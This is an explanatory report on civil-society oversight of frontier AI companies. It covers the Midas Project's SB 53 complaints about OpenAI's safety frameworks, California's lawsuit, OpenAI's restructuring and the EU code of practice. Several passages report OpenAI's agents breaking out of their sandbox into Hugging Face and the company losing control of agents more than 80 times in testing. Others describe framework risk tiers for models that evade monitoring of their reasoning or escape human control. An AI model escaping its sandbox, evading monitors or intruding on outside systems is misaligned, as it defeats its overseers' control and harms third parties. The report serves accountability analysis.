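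The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) does not say who funds the group. Its funding would matter more for a grade based on private judgement than for a comparison that any reader can check.

OpenAI nearly conceded the factual point in its system card. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks, in which OpenAI assesses whether its protections are good enough.

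OpenAI responded that its framework did not require misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It said they were needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning clearer in future versions.

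### Two readings of "in conjunction with"

The disputed phrase comes from a table in the framework that lists risks in one column and required safeguards in the next. For High cyber capability, the risk column first describes more frequent and larger attacks by criminals. It then adds that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment but does not mention autonomy.

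OpenAI's reading fits the requirement's purpose. Safeguards exist to reduce risks, and the only risk in that row that comes from the model acting by itself depends on long-range autonomy. The framework also instructs OpenAI to base its choice of safeguards on how harm could plausibly arise from the particular release.

However, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. A separate table in the framework covers models with long-range autonomy, and calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if they reach High in any tracked category. If the cyber requirement also applied only to autonomous models, it would add almost nothing. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. This suggests OpenAI should demonstrate a lack of autonomy as part of its safeguards case, not treat it as a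 reason to skip the case.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, described cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". The remark was made in passing, but ten months before anyone had a stake in how the framework was read. Gallagher reports that the AI writers Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded after the release that the language was not ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said the same.

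Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed good grounds to believe that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, although it told Nolan that its own experts had confirmed the result. Some evidence in the card suggests that the model did have this autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the hacking exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.

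OpenAI also assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading.

The Midas Project was therefore probably right that OpenAI departed from its framework as written. Whether this broke the law is less certain, partly because the requirement covers only "large-scale" internal use. OpenAI mentions internal use in the system card but not how much there was. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

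Another dispute over the same framework followed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Johnston and Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached "Critical", the top cyber rating. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. The public account of the break-in was evidence of what the models could do, but not of which safeguards OpenAI had specified by then.

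### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since broken the law at least three times by failing to publish a required risk assessment. Forlini lists three releases that match this count: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentioned the new framework's risk tiers or had a section corresponding to any of its four risk categories.

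Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to give each model a tier from one to three in all four categories. The framework's wording is looser, as the table shows.

| Risk category | Tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Closest match in the *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | High and Critical cyber capability, in nearly the same words as Tiers 2 and 3 |
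| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | High and Critical biological and chemical capability, in nearly the same words as Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Harmful manipulation | None; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" | None |
| Loss of control | Three, but "exploratory" except for AI self-improvement | A rating for AI self-improvement only |

OpenAI also writes that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It says it will publish details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", but never explicitly promises to publish a tier. However, it says it reviews the tiers for each category before deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If OpenAI followed its framework, it should at least have considered tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control before each release.

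OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that its *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It had said the same when it announced the new framework in May. This is a fairly good answer for cyber offence, because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and the definition of Critical is almost identical to that of Tier 3, so readers lost little by not seeing the tier.

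The answer does not work for loss of control, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not assess separately. The two frameworks also cover different scales of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. SB 53 sets much lower thresholds, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or damage above $1 billion, so a model could pose a risk covered by SB 53 without posing a risk of "severe harm".

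To assign GPT-6 Astra a tier for loss of control, OpenAI would have had to state publicly how far it could still trust its monitoring of the model. Tier 2 describes a model that can reliably evade detection, even when people or software monitor its written reasoning. Tier 3 describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

OpenAI did publish related evidence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, which OpenAI expanded six days after the release to explain the limits of its tests. In a safety overview, OpenAI reported that the model was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, but that it was still investigating a trend that might make future models harder to monitor. OpenAI had clearly tested for parts of the risk, but it had not published an overall conclusion in the terms of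 its own framework.

The September allegation is a strong complaint about transparency, at least for loss of control, but a weaker legal claim. OpenAI's best defence is probably the vague wording of the new framework, not the existence of the old one. If a court accepted that defence, OpenAI could follow its framework while publishing very little. If a court rejected it and found three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, about 0.0004% of the $730 billion valuation Gallagher gives.

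### The attorney general's lawsuit

By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law. It announced no action on the missing tiers.

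Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, and his office announced the case in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public.

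The introduction to the complaint names neither SB 53 nor the Midas Project. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so the state could still use it to argue that OpenAI violated SB 53. The allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" resembles the Midas Project's, but in the introduction it concerns how the company contained and monitored models during testing, not the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers. The break-in is enough to explain the lawsuit, and there is no visible sign that the Midas Project's findings influenced it.

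SB 53 would also have been an awkward basis for a case about the break-in. The law requires companies to report some critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The reports also go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished.

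The complaint contains information that comparing published documents would not have revealed. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state did not get everything it subpoenaed. It alleges that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

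### The incentive to promise less

Like the graders of the AI Safety Index, the Midas Project could not tell whether OpenAI had skipped an assessment or just kept the result private, though an investigator with access to the company's records could. Even a system card that reports every promised test doesn't show whether the company ran the tests well.

Checking whether a company kept its promises also doesn't show whether they were adequate. It is easier to catch a company breaking precise commitments than vague ones, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already done this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. The framework defined risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them.

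OpenAI's May framework similarly describes tiers without tying particular safeguards to each one, and leaves the more specific commitments in the older *Preparedness Framework*. If only the May framework is legally binding, an allegation like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would now be harder to bring under SB 53, because the requirement that OpenAI allegedly broke appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

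The policy writer Dean Ball thinks the law's flexibility may be a strength, since AI is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either. She suggests giving the job to an independent body overseen by government, like the one that sets American accounting standards. She thinks independent audits alone would not be enough. An auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework (FCF) would probably conclude that it had, "because the FCF was designed to be easy to pass".

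## Contesting OpenAI's restructuring before two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to end that control, and two groups of campaigners asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed a restructuring on 20 conditions. The charity kept the power to halt the release of an AI model, which it would have lost under the original plan, but the campaigners did not get the old structure back.

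### How the charity controlled the company

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Its legal purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", not to produce private gain for anyone. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Donors gave $130.5 million, far less than the computing power would cost, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Not For Private Gain (2025), one of the two campaigns, describes the arrangement in an open letter. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had to put the mission first. Investors' profits were capped, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would govern any AGI. In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI also made a "stop-and-assist"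 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that this unusual structure kept the company focused on its mission.

Under the December 2024 plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund work in health care, education and science.

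OpenAI needed the support of the attorneys general of Delaware and California because a charity has to use its assets for the purpose for which it received them. Attorneys general enforce the duties of a charity's directors on behalf of its beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are the public at large. Delaware's attorney general had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's because the charity holds its assets in that state. Johnson reports in *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To A For-Profit Company* that on 6 December 2024 a deputy to California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asked how it planned to transfer them.

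### OpenAI's case for restructuring

OpenAI argued that it could not raise enough money under the old structure. It could offer investors and staff only capped profits, while its competitors could offer ordinary shares. Some investors had secured the right to take money back if the company failed to simplify its structure. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reports that SoftBank could reclaim $10 billion of a $30 billion investment. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) presented its structural changes as a way to pursue its mission while competing with companies focused on private gain. It also expected the plan to make its nonprofit one of the best funded in history.

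OpenAI's need for money was mainly an argument for lifting the profit cap. The need was real, and a company that cannot afford to build leading AI models has less influence over their safety. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why simpler shares also required ending the nonprofit's control. The only reason OpenAI gave publicly was that its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The campaign replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission.

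Later events supported the campaign on this point. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion while the nonprofit still chose the company's directors. Investors were evidently willing to accept some nonprofit control, although it was weaker than before.

### Two campaigns with different aims

EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of California nonprofits, labour and civil rights groups, and foundations. On 9 April 2025, about 60 members, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to take legal action to make OpenAI account for its charitable assets before restructuring. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) describes the petition as a formal step that obliged him to respond. The coalition met with him in May, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

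Members of the coalition had in mind a precedent from the 1990s, when California let nonprofit health insurers become for-profit companies only if their charitable assets stayed in public service. Those deals produced foundations, such as the California Endowment, with no ties to the insurers' management, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the coalition put the assets at stake at "up to $300 billion". That was the valuation of the entire company, so it is only an upper limit on the charity's share.

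The open letter Not For Private Gain went to both attorneys general on 17 April. Fortune counted more than 30 signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees. Others included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several professors of corporate law. The organisers included people from Encode, which also helped draft SB 53, and from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The signatories asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, get answers to 13 questions about it, and preserve the safeguards that Altman had described to Congress. They also wanted any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision to be removed.

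Their central legal argument was that no price could compensate the charity for losing control, because it could not buy comparable influence over AGI anywhere else. They asked readers to imagine a nuclear safety charity that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sold it to a business to fund other good causes.

The two campaigns' aims partly conflicted. A foundation that followed the health insurers' example would be very rich and independent of OpenAI, but it would have no say over OpenAI's models. Not For Private Gain wanted the charity to keep control of the company, which makes it much harder for the charity to stay independent.

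Both campaigns worked from outside OpenAI, relying on its articles of incorporation, its past promises, court filings and press reports, and they judged the plan by the charity's stated purpose. Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that it had received no money from OpenAI's competitors, including Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing to block the restructuring. EyesOnOpenAI's leaders included a grant-making foundation.

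### The terms of October 2025

On 5 May 2025, less than a month after the EyesOnOpenAI petition, OpenAI changed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. SoftBank's finance chief said that from his company's perspective "nothing has really changed". A week after the announcement, Not For Private Gain (2025) called it a possible step in the right direction but asked for much more detail.

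The final terms followed on 28 October. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares them with the old structure and OpenAI's first plan. The table compares them with what the campaigners had wanted.

| What campaigners wanted | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Met for safety and security decisions, in which directors may consider only the mission; not met for anything else |
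| The nonprofit controls the company | Partly met: it alone appoints the directors, can remove them and can halt a release, but it no longer manages the business |
| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | Partly met: they can enforce the 20 conditions and the duties of the nonprofit's directors |
| The company keeps the stop-and-assist promise | Met, but the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
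| Most directors have no personal interest in the company | Partly met: a majority must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| Profits above a cap go to the nonprofit | Not met: the nonprofit got 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not met |
| The charity is independent of the company, as with the health insurers | Not met: all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board |

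The first concession, the most valuable, bars OpenAI's directors from weighing shareholders' interests when they decide whether a model is safe to release. An ordinary public benefit corporation has to weigh those interests even then. The rule doesn't cover other decisions, such as those about lobbying, where profit and the mission could also conflict.

Whether the shares were fair compensation for the cap depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The nonprofit's ordinary stake had reportedly been about 2%. Suppose, for illustration, that the investors' caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $20 billion under the old arrangement and would receive $260 billion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received more than $9 trillion under the old arrangement and would receive $2.6 trillion,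 plus the value of the warrant, under the new one. The nonprofit is therefore better off if OpenAI is very successful, but probably worse off in the extreme case the founders designed the cap for.

The warrant gives the nonprofit extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the nonprofit towards speed when it decides whether to hold back a model.

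### How much the campaigns influenced the terms

Neither campaign started the process. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which puts the start at about spring 2024. He attributed the concessions to "extensive negotiations" with OpenAI.

Two of the terms closely resemble what Not For Private Gain had proposed. In May 2025 it suggested writing the mission's priority over profit into the new company's certificate of incorporation. The October certificate includes such a clause, but it covers only safety and security. The campaign had also drawn attention to the Charter, which OpenAI's first plan did not mention. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office later called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaign had given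 state lawyers detailed, cited arguments for both terms, though the lawyers may have thought of the terms themselves.

A third resemblance, the nonprofit's power to remove the company's directors, is misleading. The campaign recommended this power three days before OpenAI's lawyers confirmed it in their letter to Bonta, but the *Financial Times* had reported in February that OpenAI was considering such powers to fend off a takeover by Musk.

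OpenAI's reference in May to civic leaders is the most direct evidence that the campaigns had an effect, but it isn't conclusive, because a company seeking approval has reason to sound responsive. The campaigns most likely made it harder for the attorneys general to approve a weak deal, and probably influenced the wording of a few conditions. OpenAI could have ignored the letters if the attorneys general hadn't had the power to object.

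### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, as part of its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes two of the subpoenas. OpenAI asked Encode about its funders, any contact with Musk, and its communications about SB 53 with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. It demanded all of the Midas Project's communications with journalists, legislators, former OpenAI employees and other campaign groups. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

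Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that it was standard procedure to have a sheriff deliver a subpoena, as one did at the home of Encode's Nathan Calvin. OpenAI had already linked its critics to Musk in a May letter to Bonta, which replied to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition and mentioned Musk nearly 20 times.

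OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk was paying its critics, since he had a commercial interest in blocking the restructuring. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with SB 53. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said he would happily have answered the funding question if OpenAI had just asked. But Kwon's explanation covers only part of what the company demanded, because OpenAI did not need a group's messages to every journalist and legislator to learn who funded the group. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and warned his employer against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

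Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm its critics with paperwork in the last weeks before the attorneys general decided. One recipient said it could not get insurance, which can threaten a small organisation more than the legal work does. Encode and the Midas Project both continued to criticise OpenAI in 2026 despite the subpoenas. Musk's case went to trial that spring, but it is unclear what the nonprofits handed over or whether OpenAI found any of the links it was looking for.

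### Monitoring the 20 conditions

Many of the conditions depend on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations to the board. It now belongs to the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. The committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

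Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. He said it had also delayed others by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best available evidence that the committee uses its power, although the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why. The information came from a competitor's lawsuit, and neither the campaigners nor the attorneys general had made it public.

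In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It found the company compliant on five, including the committee's power to halt releases, and possibly in breach of three. It could only presume compliance on eight, because no public evidence suggested otherwise. It rated one as partly met and left three open. The attorneys general are in a much better position to check compliance. Under the agreement, senior executives must be available to meet their offices at least quarterly, but the content of these meetings is private.

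The campaign's main concern was staffing. The company must provide the nonprofit with the people and resources it needs, yet the campaign found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help the committee's part-time members oversee a company with thousands of employees. Company staff may be doing this work without any public announcement, but they would be overseeing their own employer. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The campaign considered this especially worrying after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and asked what the committee had known beforehand.

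The report also noted that OpenAI still had to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October. On 9 September, OpenAI chose Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation says he will join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings without a vote. He will also keep his job as a government adviser on AI testing, and will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI. Christiano wrote in a post that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (quoted in Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*).

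*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment one year after the deal, calls his appointment the "bare minimum" because nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards. That is fair as a description of the numbers, but OpenAI chose a better person than the condition required, since it could have appointed someone with no expertise in AI safety.

The company must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. It had published none by early September 2026 and does not appear to have published one by the start of December. If it has not, the first report is late, because the restructuring took effect in late October 2025. Not For Private Gain had hoped the report would explain how the safety committee had used its powers and what resources it had.

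EyesOnOpenAI has mostly monitored the charity's money and the directors' business interests. It has asked Bonta to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project, which has a director in the coalition. Russell reports that the coalition also asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras. *OpenAI Report Card* values that contract at $20 billion and says Altman and two other OpenAI leaders own shares in Cerebras.

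The OpenAI Foundation had $167 billion by December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.6% of that sum. Private foundations in the United States have to pay out 5% a year, but the Foundation is exempt because it is legally a public charity.

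Bonta's California Department of Justice named the Foundation as a defendant, alongside the company it is supposed to oversee, in the November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

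## Convening companies and critics: the Partnership on AI and the EU code of practice

The campaigners who opposed OpenAI's restructuring sent letters and petitions, but they had no seat in the negotiations between the company and the attorneys general. Convening gives civil society groups a seat by bringing them together with companies, officials and researchers to draft guidance or settle disagreements. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that technology companies helped to found in 2016, has done this for about ten years. The European Commission, a public authority, did the same in 2024 and 2025, when about 1,000 participants commented on drafts of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

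PAI can publish a recommendation and hope that its members follow it. The EU code describes how companies can comply with a law, so its wording matters more. During the drafting, civil society groups fought over whether developers must assess risks such as discrimination and child sexual abuse images. Readers can follow what the groups won and lost in the published drafts.

### The Partnership on AI and Access Now's resignation

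Representatives of technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions set up the Partnership on AI (PAI). PAI says its original funding came from multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM, and Microsoft. It now has more than 140 member organisations, according to Resaro, a testing company that is itself a member and publishes reports with PAI.

PAI's staff write its policy papers. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* reported in 2020 that PAI published its members' names but rarely revealed which members had contributed to each paper. Readers therefore usually couldn't tell whether a charity's or a company's objection had changed the text. A long membership list also makes a paper look more widely supported than it may be.

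Access Now, an international digital rights group, was a member of the Partnership on AI for about a year. When it joined, it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding AI developers accountable for harm to human rights. It also warned in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and had to be backed by binding safeguards.

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI (PAI) in October 2020. It wrote to PAI's leaders that it had learned from its peers but had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". In a passage that the researcher Ben Green quoted on Twitter, it added that it had not found that PAI "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies".

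Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat that PAI worked closely with technology companies to change their behaviour, and she expressed hope about the results. This is hard to assess from outside, because a company may change a product after a private conversation and never mention it. PAI then can't cite the change to show critics that membership is worthwhile. Access Now had been in some of those conversations for a year and had not seen them change companies' behaviour. Its account is better evidence than a general assurance, though one member would not have seen everything.

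PAI had taken some definite positions by then. For example, it opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, a substantive stance on a civil rights issue. But that stance probably had little effect on the six original funders, since software for criminal courts isn't central to their business. A PAI position that a major funder had strongly resisted would be a better test of civil society's influence.

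### The assurance reports with Resaro

The Partnership on AI's recent work with Resaro aims to develop the market and institutions for AI assurance. In their first joint report, addressed to policymakers, they describe the existing system as incomplete and fragmented. They want to build on the "quality infrastructure" of standards, testing and certification that other industries already use. They expect independent assurance to improve AI systems, reduce risk and help companies show that they comply with regulations.

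The second joint report, Resaro and Partnership on AI's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, applies the idea to particular uses of AI, including legal research and maritime surveillance for public safety. They released it on 19 May 2026 at a closed-door session in Singapore where, according to Resaro (2026), participants worked through practical testing problems. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* lists those present as businesses adopting AI, public sector leaders and assurance practitioners. The list doesn't include civil society groups or anyone representing people who might come under maritime surveillance.

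PAI gives civil society a larger role in its publications. Its *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026), which is mainly about unequal access to assurance around the world, again lists civil society groups as possible assessors, along with academics and law firms, although this doesn't give them access to a company's models or records. In *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit*, its response to the New Delhi summit that February, PAI also tied assurance to civil society engagement and argued that a handful of companies and countries should not determine AI's future alone.

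Resaro sells AI testing, so it would benefit if policymakers encouraged more of it. Its experience is still useful, because a company that tests AI systems knows which standards and documents are missing. But policymakers should also ask people who don't sell assurance how much it costs and whether it is worth buying.

### The legal function of the EU code

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

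The Act leaves most of the practical detail to technical standards, which will take years to write. The code of practice fills the gap. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and developers who sign it can use it to do so. Developers who don't sign have to show compliance by other means.

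Some commentators go further and say that signing creates a legal presumption. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) refers to a "presumption of compliance", and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a similar phrase. The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious and states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory could therefore, in principle, follow the code and still be found in breach of the Act. In practice, a company that follows an officially approved method is unlikely to be the regulator's first target, so risks the code leaves out may get little attention.

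### Four drafts in nine months

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, organised the drafting. It held a consultation that drew 427 submissions, then opened a plenary on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Participants in the drafting included AI developers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics, according to the European Commission.

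The plenary had four working groups, covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text. Participants could speak at working group meetings or send written comments, usually within two weeks.

The chairs published the first draft in November 2024 and asked for comments by 28 November. They received 354 responses, about 27 for each chair or vice-chair, and had roughly three weeks to consider them before publishing a second draft in December. In the opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) admitted that they had concentrated on clarifications and "may not have addressed" some other points yet. A charity whose comment had no effect could not tell whether the chairs had rejected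 it or run out of time.

The third draft came out in March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The process involved more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and more than 1,600 written responses, according to a closing message to participants reproduced by CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies.

In each round, AI developers could also discuss the text directly with the chairs in separate workshops. The European Commission justified these workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers. In January 2025, for example, the working groups met in the week of the 13th, and the Commission planned a workshop for developers the week after. According to the Commission, the chairs also planned extra workshops after the third draft for civil society and for businesses that build on the models.

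Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, investigated the process through interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), they concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. In one of these papers, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* states that a few leading American companies had one-to-one meetings and were the only ones to see the latest version near the end of the process.

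There is a reasonable case for separate technical meetings. The chairs needed to know whether developers could carry out the tests the code described, and only developers could tell them. This doesn't explain why some companies should see a late draft when other participants could not.

Companies had a second advantage because the code was voluntary. It would have achieved little if the big developers had refused to sign, as several had threatened to do, whereas a charity could only threaten to criticise the result.

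### What happened to discrimination and abuse images

The most contested part of the safety chapter was the list of risks developers must assess. Civil society groups cared particularly about discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made or shared without the subject's consent. The table shows how each of the four versions treated these risks. "Compulsory" means a company had to treat the risk as systemic.

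| Version | Discrimination | Privacy | Child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Compulsory if large-scale | Companies may add it | Open question |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Companies must consider adding it | Companies must consider adding them |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional | Optional |
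| Final text, July 2025 | Companies must consider it | Companies must consider it | Companies must consider them |

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) listed large-scale discrimination among six compulsory risks and asked participants how to handle the two kinds of abuse images. The second draft put those images on a secondary list, which companies had to consider when looking for further risks.

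The third draft left only four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. It added discrimination to the secondary list, which it renamed to describe the contents as risks for "potential consideration". *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), explains that companies had to consider a risk on this list if it was reasonably foreseeable. They had to assess it further only if it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Companies had to define a level of risk they would not accept only for the four compulsory risks.

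The chairs gave three main reasons for the change:

- Many developers already had safety frameworks built around the four risks, so a similar list would make compliance easier.
- Other laws dealt better with discrimination, privacy and illegal content. The chairs pointed to the AI Act's separate rules for finished AI systems, to data protection law and to the Digital Services Act.
- The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, whereas much older and simpler software can also discriminate.

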